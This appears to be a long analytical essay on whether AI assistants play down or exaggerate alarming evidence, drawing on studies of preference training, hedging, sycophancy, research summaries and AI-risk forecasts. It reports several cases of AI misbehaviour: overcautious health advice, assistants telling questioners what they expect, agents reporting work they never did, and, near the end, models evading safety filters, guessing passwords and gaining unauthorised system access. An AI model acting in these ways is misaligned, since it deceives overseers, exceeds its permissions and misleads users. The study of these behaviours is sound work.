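*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. We can see where it comes from in a case with only two kinds of answer, alarming and mild. Let *q*₀ be the original share of alarming answers, *q* the share after training, and *r*ₐ and *r*ₘ the rewards for alarming and mild answers. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

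*q* *r*ₐ + (1 − *q*) *r*ₘ − *β* [*q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))].

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*₀/(1 − *q*₀) · exp((*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ)/*β*).

So training multiplies the odds of an alarming answer by a factor that depends on the difference in reward and on *β*. Suppose that 30% of the original model's draft answers state the alarming reading of some evidence, that raters score those answers 1 point lower, and that *β* is 0.5. The factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The alarming answers now carry a weight of 0.30 × 0.135 = 0.041 against 0.70 for the rest, and their share is 0.041/0.741, or about 5.5%. The result is sensitive to *β*:

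| *β* | Share of alarming answers after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |

Raters don't need a strong aversion to alarm to produce a gap of 1 point. In the usual statistical model of such comparisons, a rater picks the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 73% for a gap of 1. Raters can prefer the alarming answer in 27% of comparisons, and the resulting assistant may still give it only about 6% of the time. If raters choose the milder answer just 55% of the time, the share of alarming answers falls from 30% to 22%.

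By the same arithmetic, if raters instead scored alarming answers 1 point higher, training would raise the share of those answers from 30% to 76%. The formula explains how training amplifies a preference, but we need other evidence to know which preference raters have.

The example also idealises the training by describing the optimum, which a real training run only approaches. It takes the reward as given, although *A Unifying Lens* warns that the scoring model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, and that hard training against it can produce answers that score highly but are no better. The example also treats all alarming answers alike. Raters might dislike "the model conceals its errors" but like "the model concealed its error in 6 of 200 runs", and training would then favour the more precise warning. Finally, the original 30% is how often the drafts state the alarming reading,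 not the probability that it is true. A good assistant would give both readings with their probabilities instead of picking one.

A refinement meant to make the method safer might produce caution even if raters have no dislike of alarm. *A Unifying Lens* describes methods that use several scoring models and either take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose alarming and mild answers earn the same average score, but the scores for alarming answers vary more between models, perhaps because the models were trained on few such examples. If the penalty lowers the alarming answers' scores by half a point and *β* is 0.5, the share of alarming answers falls from 30% to 13.6%. Similarly, a panel may omit whatever its members cannot agree on. The penalty would also suppress an unusually reassuring answer. I know of no developer who has reported such an effect.

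### What raters seem to reward

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available scoring models, most of them among the best at the time, on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good scoring model should prefer the version of a wrong answer that admits doubt, but all five significantly preferred the version without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

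This is evidence against the idea that preference training rewards timid wording. But it concerns short factual questions, and hedging is only one form of caution. "There is no evidence of concealment" and "the model conceals its errors" are equally direct. A scoring model that rewards firm statements would score both above a hedged one, but might still score the reassuring sentence above the alarming one.

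Developers can also overcorrect a bias. An older scoring model in the study gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who tries to stop an assistant from exaggerating could likewise make it too cautious.

Training against harm is another possible source of caution. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that developers have pushed models so far towards "harmlessness" that their answers about health are overcautious, and calls this unethical and dangerous. This kind of caution affects what an assistant recommends, and it often exaggerates a danger. Telling everyone with a headache to see a doctor, for example, if anything makes the headache sound worse than it is. A rater who rewards that answer might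 also reward an assistant for being cautious about what it asserts and answering every worrying study with "more research is needed", which makes the danger sound smaller.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

An assistant has no grants or credibility of its own to lose. If it leans towards mild conclusions, the unequal penalties that might have shaped the scientists' estimates must have influenced it through its training texts or the people who trained it.

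Those people may well face such penalties. When an assistant tells a user that a safe medicine is deadly, the user can check, complain and post a screenshot, and the developer has an embarrassing example to train against. When it gives a bland summary of a study that deserved a warning, the user usually never finds out. A rater who compares two summaries of a paper without having read it has the same difficulty, because an unsupported alarm looks like a mistake but a missing one looks like balance. Developers who correct errors as complaints come in would then reduce false alarms and leave missed dangers alone, without anyone having chosen that balance.

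A company may also have a commercial reason to prefer mild answers about AI systems, since the danger concerns its own product. Kauk's results are evidence against a crude version of this suspicion. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of answers, although they could have chosen criminals instead. Their estimates of the risk also rose with price, from about 7% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million units of input text to 13.2% for one costing $16. The expensive models are usually more capable, and presumably they receive no less preference training than the cheap ones. If that training mainly suppressed alarming answers about AI, we would expect the expensive models to give lower estimates. But an assistant could give frank answers about extinction in general and still be too mild about a particular test of a particular product.

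### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that set out how their assistants should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow it.

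The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version of the spec, including "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't be sycophantic" and a rule that no topic is off limits apart from certain prohibited content. None of these rules requires mild conclusions. An assistant that took objectivity and candour seriously would have to report an alarming finding that the evidence supports.

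Such rules are hard to turn into scores. Anyone can see whether an answer contains a caveat, but only a rater who knows the evidence can judge whether it needed one. Raters who apply "Express uncertainty" in a hurry may reward caveats whether or not they are needed, and an AI system that rates answers against a written list could make the same mistake many thousands of times. The rule about objectivity is similarly hard to apply when an official body may be wrong. If an assessment gives a narrow range and the papers behind it support a wider one, a rater who equates objectivity with the official position will mark down an assistant that reports the wider range.

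Some of the uncertainty that assistants express may be a trained habit. A LessWrong post, *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, argues that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to express uncertainty about its own nature, so the uncertainty isn't simply the result of Claude considering the question. The forecasting company FutureSearch noticed a similar pattern when Claude forecast political events: its final answer was less confident than its own analysis warranted. FutureSearch wonders whether this is a safety feature, meant to keep the model steady when the evidence is surprising. Such a habit would make an assistant slow to accept any surprising finding, good or bad, and would affect alarming findings most if they are usually the surprising ones.

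### Severe illnesses

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested whether assistants become more evasive as the subject becomes more serious in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*. In March 2025, they gave four assistants questions from simulated patients about what words such as "rare" or "common" meant when describing a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted how often the assistants gave no number.

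| Assistant | No number, all questions | Severe condition | Anxious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

A severe condition multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. An assistant that withheld the number half the time would withhold it 76% of the time when the condition was severe and 82% of the time when the wording was anxious. The risk word stayed the same, so the assistants were reacting to the stakes and the patient's mood. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that an assistant says less because the subject is frightening.

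Yet a patient who is told only that a side effect is "rare" is likely to overestimate the risk a hundredfold or more. Under European Commission guidelines, the word means that 0.01% to 0.1% of patients are affected, but people on average take it to mean about 10%. When the researchers required the assistants to give a number, the average for "rare" was 4.2%, still more than forty times the official upper limit. With an alarming test result, the effect of leaving out the number is harder to predict. If a test found that a model concealed its errors 3% of the time, and an assistant reported only that it did so "occasionally", one reader might think of 0.1% and another of 20%.

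Newer models may behave differently. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested later assistants on questions about unruptured aneurysms, weak spots in a brain artery. GPT-5.4 hedged less and cited medical guidelines more often when the patient feared a rupture than when the patient feared the treatment, with 1.03 hedges per 100 words compared with 1.35. Claude Opus 4.6 added disclaimers to more than 93% of its answers in both cases. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because it compared two kinds of fear and didn't count missing numbers. But it gives no sign that fear itself makes current assistants hedge.

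### Environmental problems

Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his students asked four chatbots the same questions about nine environmental problems, covering their causes, consequences and solutions. He summarises the study in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*. The chatbots avoided radical solutions and preferred gradual ones, such as cleaner technology, public awareness and education. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, and hardly ever used the term "environmental justice". Van der Ven considers these cautious solutions far too slow for the time left to avert environmental crises.

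His finding is about remedies, and an assistant could describe a crisis in full and still recommend only modest ones, such as recycling. One idea he found missing was an end to economic growth, but whether the chatbots should have proposed it is partly a political question that climate evidence can't settle. The chatbots may also have proposed mostly incremental policies because most published policy advice is incremental, in which case they summarised it faithfully and the complaint is about the literature. To find out whether chatbots add caution, someone would have to compare their proposals with those in the texts they learned from.

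*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares van der Ven's result with a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that models expressed pro-environmental values that largely matched those of human respondents. An assistant can apparently share people's concern about a problem and still favour the less disruptive solutions.

### When assistants help to write the assessments

Al Khourdajie, in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, writes that the climate literature is growing exponentially and becoming harder for the IPCC to synthesise. Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments*, discuss the opportunities and difficulties of using AI alongside human experts in this work. If assistants draft parts of an assessment and later models learn from the published text,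 a small bias could grow with each cycle.

How far it would grow depends on what the later models learn from. Suppose that the original papers always support a sea-level rise of 60 cm. Each new assistant forms its estimate by giving a weight *w* to the previous assessment and 1 − *w* to the papers, and then shades the result down by 5%. The authors print what it drafts. If *a* is the figure in one assessment, the next one contains

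0.95 × [*w* *a* + (1 − *w*) × 60].

If the correct figure is 60 cm, the first assisted assessment gives 57 cm whatever the value of *w*. With *w* = 0.5, the next two give 55.6 and 54.9 cm, and the series settles at about 54.3 cm, which roughly doubles the original bias. With *w* = 0.9, it keeps falling to about 39 cm. The loop is therefore dangerous mainly when new models learn from earlier assessments and seldom from the research itself. That is likely if summaries are free to read and widely quoted while the papers are behind paywalls.

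An upward bias would accumulate in the same way. The IPCC's timetable would slow the accumulation in either direction, because developers replace their models many times between full assessments, and the new models may have different biases. Reviewers who know the papers could also stop it by objecting, for example, that the papers support 60 cm and the draft gives 57. They would be less likely to catch the error if they asked an assistant to check the draft.

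## Why assistants might overclaim or follow the questioner instead

Most experiments on how assistants summarise research have found that they drop the conditions attached to a result, which makes it sound broader or firmer than the research supports. If this is their main weakness, rather than a habit of understating figures, they could exaggerate alarming findings about AI as easily as play them down. They may also have no consistent bias, and give each questioner the answer that person seems to expect.

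### Dropped conditions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full reports of clinical studies. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantifier, stated a result about a past sample in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation.

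In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at either of two weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and it included the word "safe", which did not appear in the researchers' concluding sentence.

The table gives the number of broad conclusions for 100 medical abstracts when the request was simply to summarise.

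| Text | Broad conclusions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

The errors were overwhelmingly toward broader conclusions. ChatGPT-4o added a broad conclusion to 48 summaries and removed one from only 3. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions and the abstracts contained 20. A larger sample might have confirmed that difference.

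People who summarise research exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had written summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. For the same 100 clinical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, 55% of the models' would. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

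Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the evidence justified the wider claim, so a broad conclusion may still be true. They also noticed that many of the broad summaries kept words such as "may" and "suggests", so an assistant can sound cautious while leaving out the conditions that matter. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) similarly found that machine-written text had about twice the density of "performed" hesitancy markers as text by either of two groups of human writers.

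### Newer models and longer reports

The models in that study are now old, but newer systems do the same. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for sources and write a research report. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that qualified or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers call a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially misleading, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

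These shares are probably too high. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags. The study also counts a claim as faulty only if it is stronger than the evidence, so it doesn't measure how many claims were too weak.

The assistants overclaimed partly because they had not read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna 19%, so they often missed the qualifications in the body of a paper. When the researchers supplied the full documents and added instructions to match each claim to its evidence, Sonnet 5's share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25% and Luna's from 29% to 12%. Either measure alone had a much smaller effect. Overclaiming of this kind does not come from a preference for bold statements, so it should be as common in claims about safety as in claims about danger.

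Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the smaller task of rewording single sentences. They had models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, or rewrite them for other readers, and used another model to judge whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Most of the five models in the main comparison raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In summaries of whole abstracts, increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to 1, though the team has not yet checked its method for judging summaries against human judgements.

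Whether the wording became more or less certain depended on the task as well as the model. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it raised the certainty in 15% of cases and lowered it in 31%. When it paraphrased radiology reports, it raised the certainty in 16% and lowered it in 3%. Belem and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with each scientific finding, and the answers had almost no relation to how the models changed the wording. This counts against the idea that a model strengthens the claims it agrees with and weakens the others.

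Most of the models strengthened between half and three-quarters of the tentative scientific findings, but they also weakened between a fifth and a half of the firm ones. If this applies to AI research, they might report an early hint of sabotage too confidently and a checked count, such as 6 concealed errors in 200 runs, too tentatively.

### Choosing a word for a probability

In these studies a reader has to decide how certain the source was. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues avoided that difficulty by giving nine models forecasts whose probability they had set themselves. Each forecast was a list of 100 figures drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters

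*α* = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and *β* = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1.

Here *m* is the most likely value and *k* controls how tightly the figures cluster around it. The researchers used ten values of each. They presented the forecast as being about a flood, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, a restaurant or a sighting of the northern lights. They asked the models to pick one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

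All nine models overstated the probability on average, measured against reference values for the likelihood terms. GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 percentage point, and its typical error in either direction was 8 points, compared with 24 to 41 points for seven of the others. Overstating a probability exaggerates danger only when the predicted event is harmful, such as a flood; it makes a forecast about a winning bet more optimistic.

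High stakes made no systematic difference to the models' scores, but the scores mostly measure whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities. A model could consistently use milder words for floods than for equally likely events involving restaurants and still get the same score, so the result doesn't rule out that frightening subjects make models more timid.

For uncertainty, all the models stayed near the middle of the scale, with terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the figures. The test is a little unfair to them. The standard deviation of a Beta distribution with these parameters is

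√(*αβ* / (*k*²(*k* + 1))).

With *m* = 0.25, the spread is about 6 percentage points at the lowest value of *k* in the test (50) and 1.4 points at the highest (950). None of the forecasts was vague enough to warrant "completely uncertain", and the score penalises a model for leaving terms unused. But a model still loses information if it rates spreads of 6 points and 1.4 points as equally certain. When the evidence is strong, that error makes the conclusion sound weaker than it is.

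### Marking down the hedged answer

Assistants increasingly judge other people's writing as well as producing their own, and in that role they may favour boldness. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, simulated job interviews with two versions of each answer. The content was the same, but one version included phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, which is 20% lower. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, close to the result of dividing the gap by the lower score instead.)

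The hedges also changed what the models inferred about the candidate's knowledge. Llama 70B credited the candidate with a clear understanding of the subject in 5 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones.

The result carries over only partly to research. The models were fairly small even for 2025, and all the interviews were for software jobs. More importantly, a hedge means different things in the two settings. An interviewer wants to know what the candidate knows, and "I think" could be a reasonable, if weak, sign of doubt. In a paper, researchers use "may" to show how strong the evidence is, and a good judge of research should give them credit for using it correctly. Kharchenko and colleagues did not test whether models can make that distinction.

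An assistant that mistakes hedging for incompetence might play down alarming findings even if it has no aversion to alarm. Suppose one team reports cautiously that a model may have sabotaged a task, and another reports flatly that the same model passed its tests. The assistant would give more weight to the second team. It would discount scientists' warnings because they were worded with the reticence that Hansen described.

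### Agreeing with the questioner

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match its answers to the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. Belem and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that documented it in language models. Those experiments predate the current assistants, so they show that sycophancy can arise but not how strong it is today.

Preference training could easily teach an assistant to follow the questioner. Raters may prefer the summary that matches what they already believe, whether that is an alarming one because they think a model is dangerous or a mild one because they think it is safe. If the assistant can infer the questioner's view from the question, the summary that earns more reward will depend on that view. With the figures from the earlier reward example, an assistant that began with 30% alarming answers would end up giving them to 76% of worried users and about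 5% of unworried ones.

An assistant could tell people what they expect to hear about the test with 6 concealed errors in 200 runs without misstating any number. Suppose someone says they are worried about the model hiding its mistakes and asks what the test found. The assistant might answer: "The test confirmed that the model conceals its own errors. The true rate could be above 6%, which would mean thousands of hidden errors in ordinary use." If someone else remarks that the test seems to have gone well, the assistant might reply: "Yes, the model reported its errors in 97% of runs, and the true rate of concealment may be as low as 1.4%." Each answer gives only the end of the interval that fits the questioner's view.

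An average over many users could hide this completely. Suppose that the assistant forms its estimate by giving a weight of 0.7 to the evidence, which supports 3%, and 0.3 to the user's own guess. A worried user who guesses 20% is told

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.1%,

and a reassured user who guesses 0% is told 2.1%. The signed errors are +5.1 and −0.9 percentage points. If 15% of users are worried and the rest reassured, the average error is zero, although nobody has received the right figure. The harm depends on which users act on the answer. A company about to release the model probably hopes that the test went well.

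A question can also lead an assistant to overclaim without revealing what the questioner believes. Singha Roy and colleagues observed more overclaiming when systems were asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the question presupposes that one of them is. The systems dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Questions such as "Is this model safe to release?" and "What is the most dangerous thing this test found?" create similar pressure to give a verdict.

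However, the evidence that assistants agree with worried users is mixed. In the medical experiment by Jackson and colleagues, anxious patients were less likely to get a number at all, whereas agreeing with them would have meant confirming their fear. An assistant that tries to calm frightened people might give a worried questioner the milder summary, reversing the two answers above.

### Confident and too mild

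How certain a statement sounds and how serious a danger it describes are separate matters. A summary of the 200 runs can be wrong about either, in either direction:

| | Too certain | Too tentative |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger too large** | "The model habitually conceals its errors." | "The model may well conceal most of its errors." |
| **Danger too small** | "The model is safe." | "There are hints that it might occasionally omit an error." |

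A study that counts overconfident claims would flag both sentences in the left-hand column, although one exaggerates the danger and the other denies it, so we can't tell from its total which way the assistant leans on danger. The summary of the dulaglutide trial belongs at the bottom left because it was both overconfident and reassuring. Singha Roy and colleagues give another example, about a technique for training a shared model without pooling everyone's data. The report claimed that the technique worked "while strictly preserving the privacy boundaries" of the institutions involved, and the judge gave that claim the worst possible score. According to the researchers' evidence, privacy attacks remained possible.

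Overclaiming is good evidence against the version of the inheritance argument in which assistants pick up the hedged tone of expert prose and apply it everywhere. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they repeat expert conclusions that were already too mild. For example, a panel might estimate that the sea will rise by 0.4 metres at the invented coast when the papers support 0.6. An assistant that then states flatly "the sea will rise by 0.4 metres" has copied the panel's error and removed its hedges.

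Overconfidence can create an understatement that the source did not contain. "The sea will rise by 0.6 metres" gives the right central estimate but omits the tail, which accounted for most of the expected damage in the earlier calculation. Singha Roy and colleagues describe systems that reduce conflicting sources to a single narrative, and Oppenheimer and Oreskes described much the same result in expert panels that want to speak with one voice.

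The case for expecting assistants to overclaim is strongest when they summarise a single alarming paper. Such a paper usually has limits that make its finding milder, such as an artificial situation, a single model and behaviour that appeared in only a few runs. If an assistant leaves these out, "concealed its error in 6 of 200 test runs" becomes "conceals its errors", and readers will be more alarmed than they should be. Publication bias, the under-reporting of studies that found nothing, could add to this, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that models may fail to allow for it. If tests that catch a model lying are more likely to be published than tests that don't, an assistant that relies on published papers will overestimate the danger. I therefore expect exaggeration when somebody asks about one worrying study. I am less sure which way an assistant would err when it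 is asked whether a model is safe and has to weigh that study against many reassuring ones.

Assistants also run experiments and report on them, and overclaiming in these reports can easily produce false comfort. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews several studies of such reports. One of them, *Into the Unknown*, attributed most of the 114 integrity failures it recorded to work that the system claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the system's own records. Suppose an assistant has to test a model 200 times, stops after 50 runs without seeing any concealment, and reports 200 clean runs. If the true rate of concealment is 3%, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the runs it completed are weak evidence of safety. The chance of 200 clean runs is only 0.2%, so a reader who believed the report would wrongly conclude that the tests had almost ruled out a 3% rate.

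## How experts and assistants have judged evidence about AI

An assistant that faithfully repeats what experts write about AI will understate its dangers only if the experts do. Anyone can compare old climate projections with thermometer and satellite measurements. AI experts have a shorter record, and most of their forecasts that can now be checked are about what AI systems can do. These forecasts provide little evidence about danger, but they can show whether experts avoid startling numbers.

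### Forecasts of capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). On some older questions whose outcomes are now known, domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long passages of text).

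Three misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a bias, because the same general improvement in language models raises all three scores. It is safer to count them as a single surprise. The median also doesn't show that some people expected fast progress. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, a quarter of superforecasters predicted that the best system would solve at least 60% by 2030.

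*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from the spring of 2026, will soon provide a better test. Its questions concern the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. On these forecasts, task length would double roughly every seven months for the remaining eight months or so of 2026, then only every two and a half to three years until some point in 2030.

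The median expert seems to expect progress to continue for the rest of the year and then slow sharply. This is what one would expect from people who accept a trend in the near term but are reluctant to extend it further, though medians of separate questions need not describe any one person's view, and a slowdown may well come. The median superforecaster expected the 8-hour mark to be reached by 2028, and the median member of the public not until 2037, so on this question greater expertise went with forecasts of faster progress.

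Quoting the median also leaves out most of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts.

About half of the total variance came from experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the pooled forecasts for some event had a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance would be 100. A typical expert's own uncertainty would account for about 50 of that, which is a standard deviation of about 7 years. Someone who consults a single expert, even a candid one, will therefore hear a range about 30% too narrow. An assistant that reports only the panel's median omits both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

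Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The experts may have been timid, or they may equally have been sensibly discounting claims from people who raise money on the promise of their products.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for the first year. Progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

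They deserve credit for publishing predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but the scenario was not a survey of experts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He adds that so much detail makes any particular story less likely to come true. The 65% therefore measures the error of a few people who expected unusually fast progress.

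The two findings are also compatible. Suppose the best systems score 20 on some test today, and the forecast for a year from now is 60 in the scenario and 35 from the median expert. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the score after a year is 20 + 0.65 × 40 = 46. That is below the scenario's forecast and above the median expert's, so the forecasts of an assistant trained on both could be too high or too low.

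Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a broader group of forecasters expected more AI progress in 2025 than occurred, which is harder to reconcile with the institute's claim. Its author thinks that some individuals should change their views because of this, but that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change theirs much. The record suggests that experts often underestimate AI capabilities, but the 2025 results show that they don't always do so.

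### From capability to danger

A person can predict AI test scores correctly and still misjudge what they mean. Epoch AI observes that people may expect human-level AI to take a long time either because they expect scores to rise slowly or because they doubt that the scores measure the right thing, and it calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would follow if AI could automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a similar split, which better measurements of the same ability would not settle: some experts thought years of progress might be compressed into months and transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic.

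Judging whether a system is dangerous takes more than judging its capability, because a very capable system might do exactly what its developers want. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the prediction "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong, and that for now "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". This slightly overstates the point, since developers do measure how often a model conceals errors in a test, and the 6 cases in the 200-run example would be such a measurement. But the reader is right about the overall verdict, which depends on how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

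There is also no single consensus on alignment for an assistant to inherit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, that the true risk keeps rising until it materialises, and that the absence of a big disaster counts only modestly against this. A forum post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calls the predictions of *AI 2027* "way off" and forecasts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of that year. Assistants have learned from texts of both kinds.

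The nearest counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report did not combine these views into a joint estimate, which avoids the problem that Oppenheimer and Oreskes called univocality. But this also makes it easy for an assistant to err, because it can mention any one of the three views alone and still cite a respectable source.

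### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

The most detailed assessment of a particular model usually comes from the company that made it. Since at least 2025, Anthropic has rated misalignment risk, the risk that its models act harmfully against people's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models' own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached much the same conclusion.

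Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 with a system card, a long document about a model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) puts the alignment risk at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", an especially capable model from earlier in the year. Alignment risk here means the chance that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models substantially enable significant harm. The rating depends on what the models can do, how they tend to behave and how well the company can detect problems, so it is not a grade for Opus 5's character.

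Anthropic gave two main reasons for leaving the rating unchanged: Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, and it did not seem to have more worrying tendencies. However, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. One early version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception.

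According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off, and they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had intentionally given it internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, from January.

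Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk changed in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the company's new Risk Report to 14 August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes the risk as "low rather than very low" and refers to that report for the reason. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the risk "remains" low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far on the company's broadest alignment test, though someone who compared only the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might conclude that the newer model was worse behaved.

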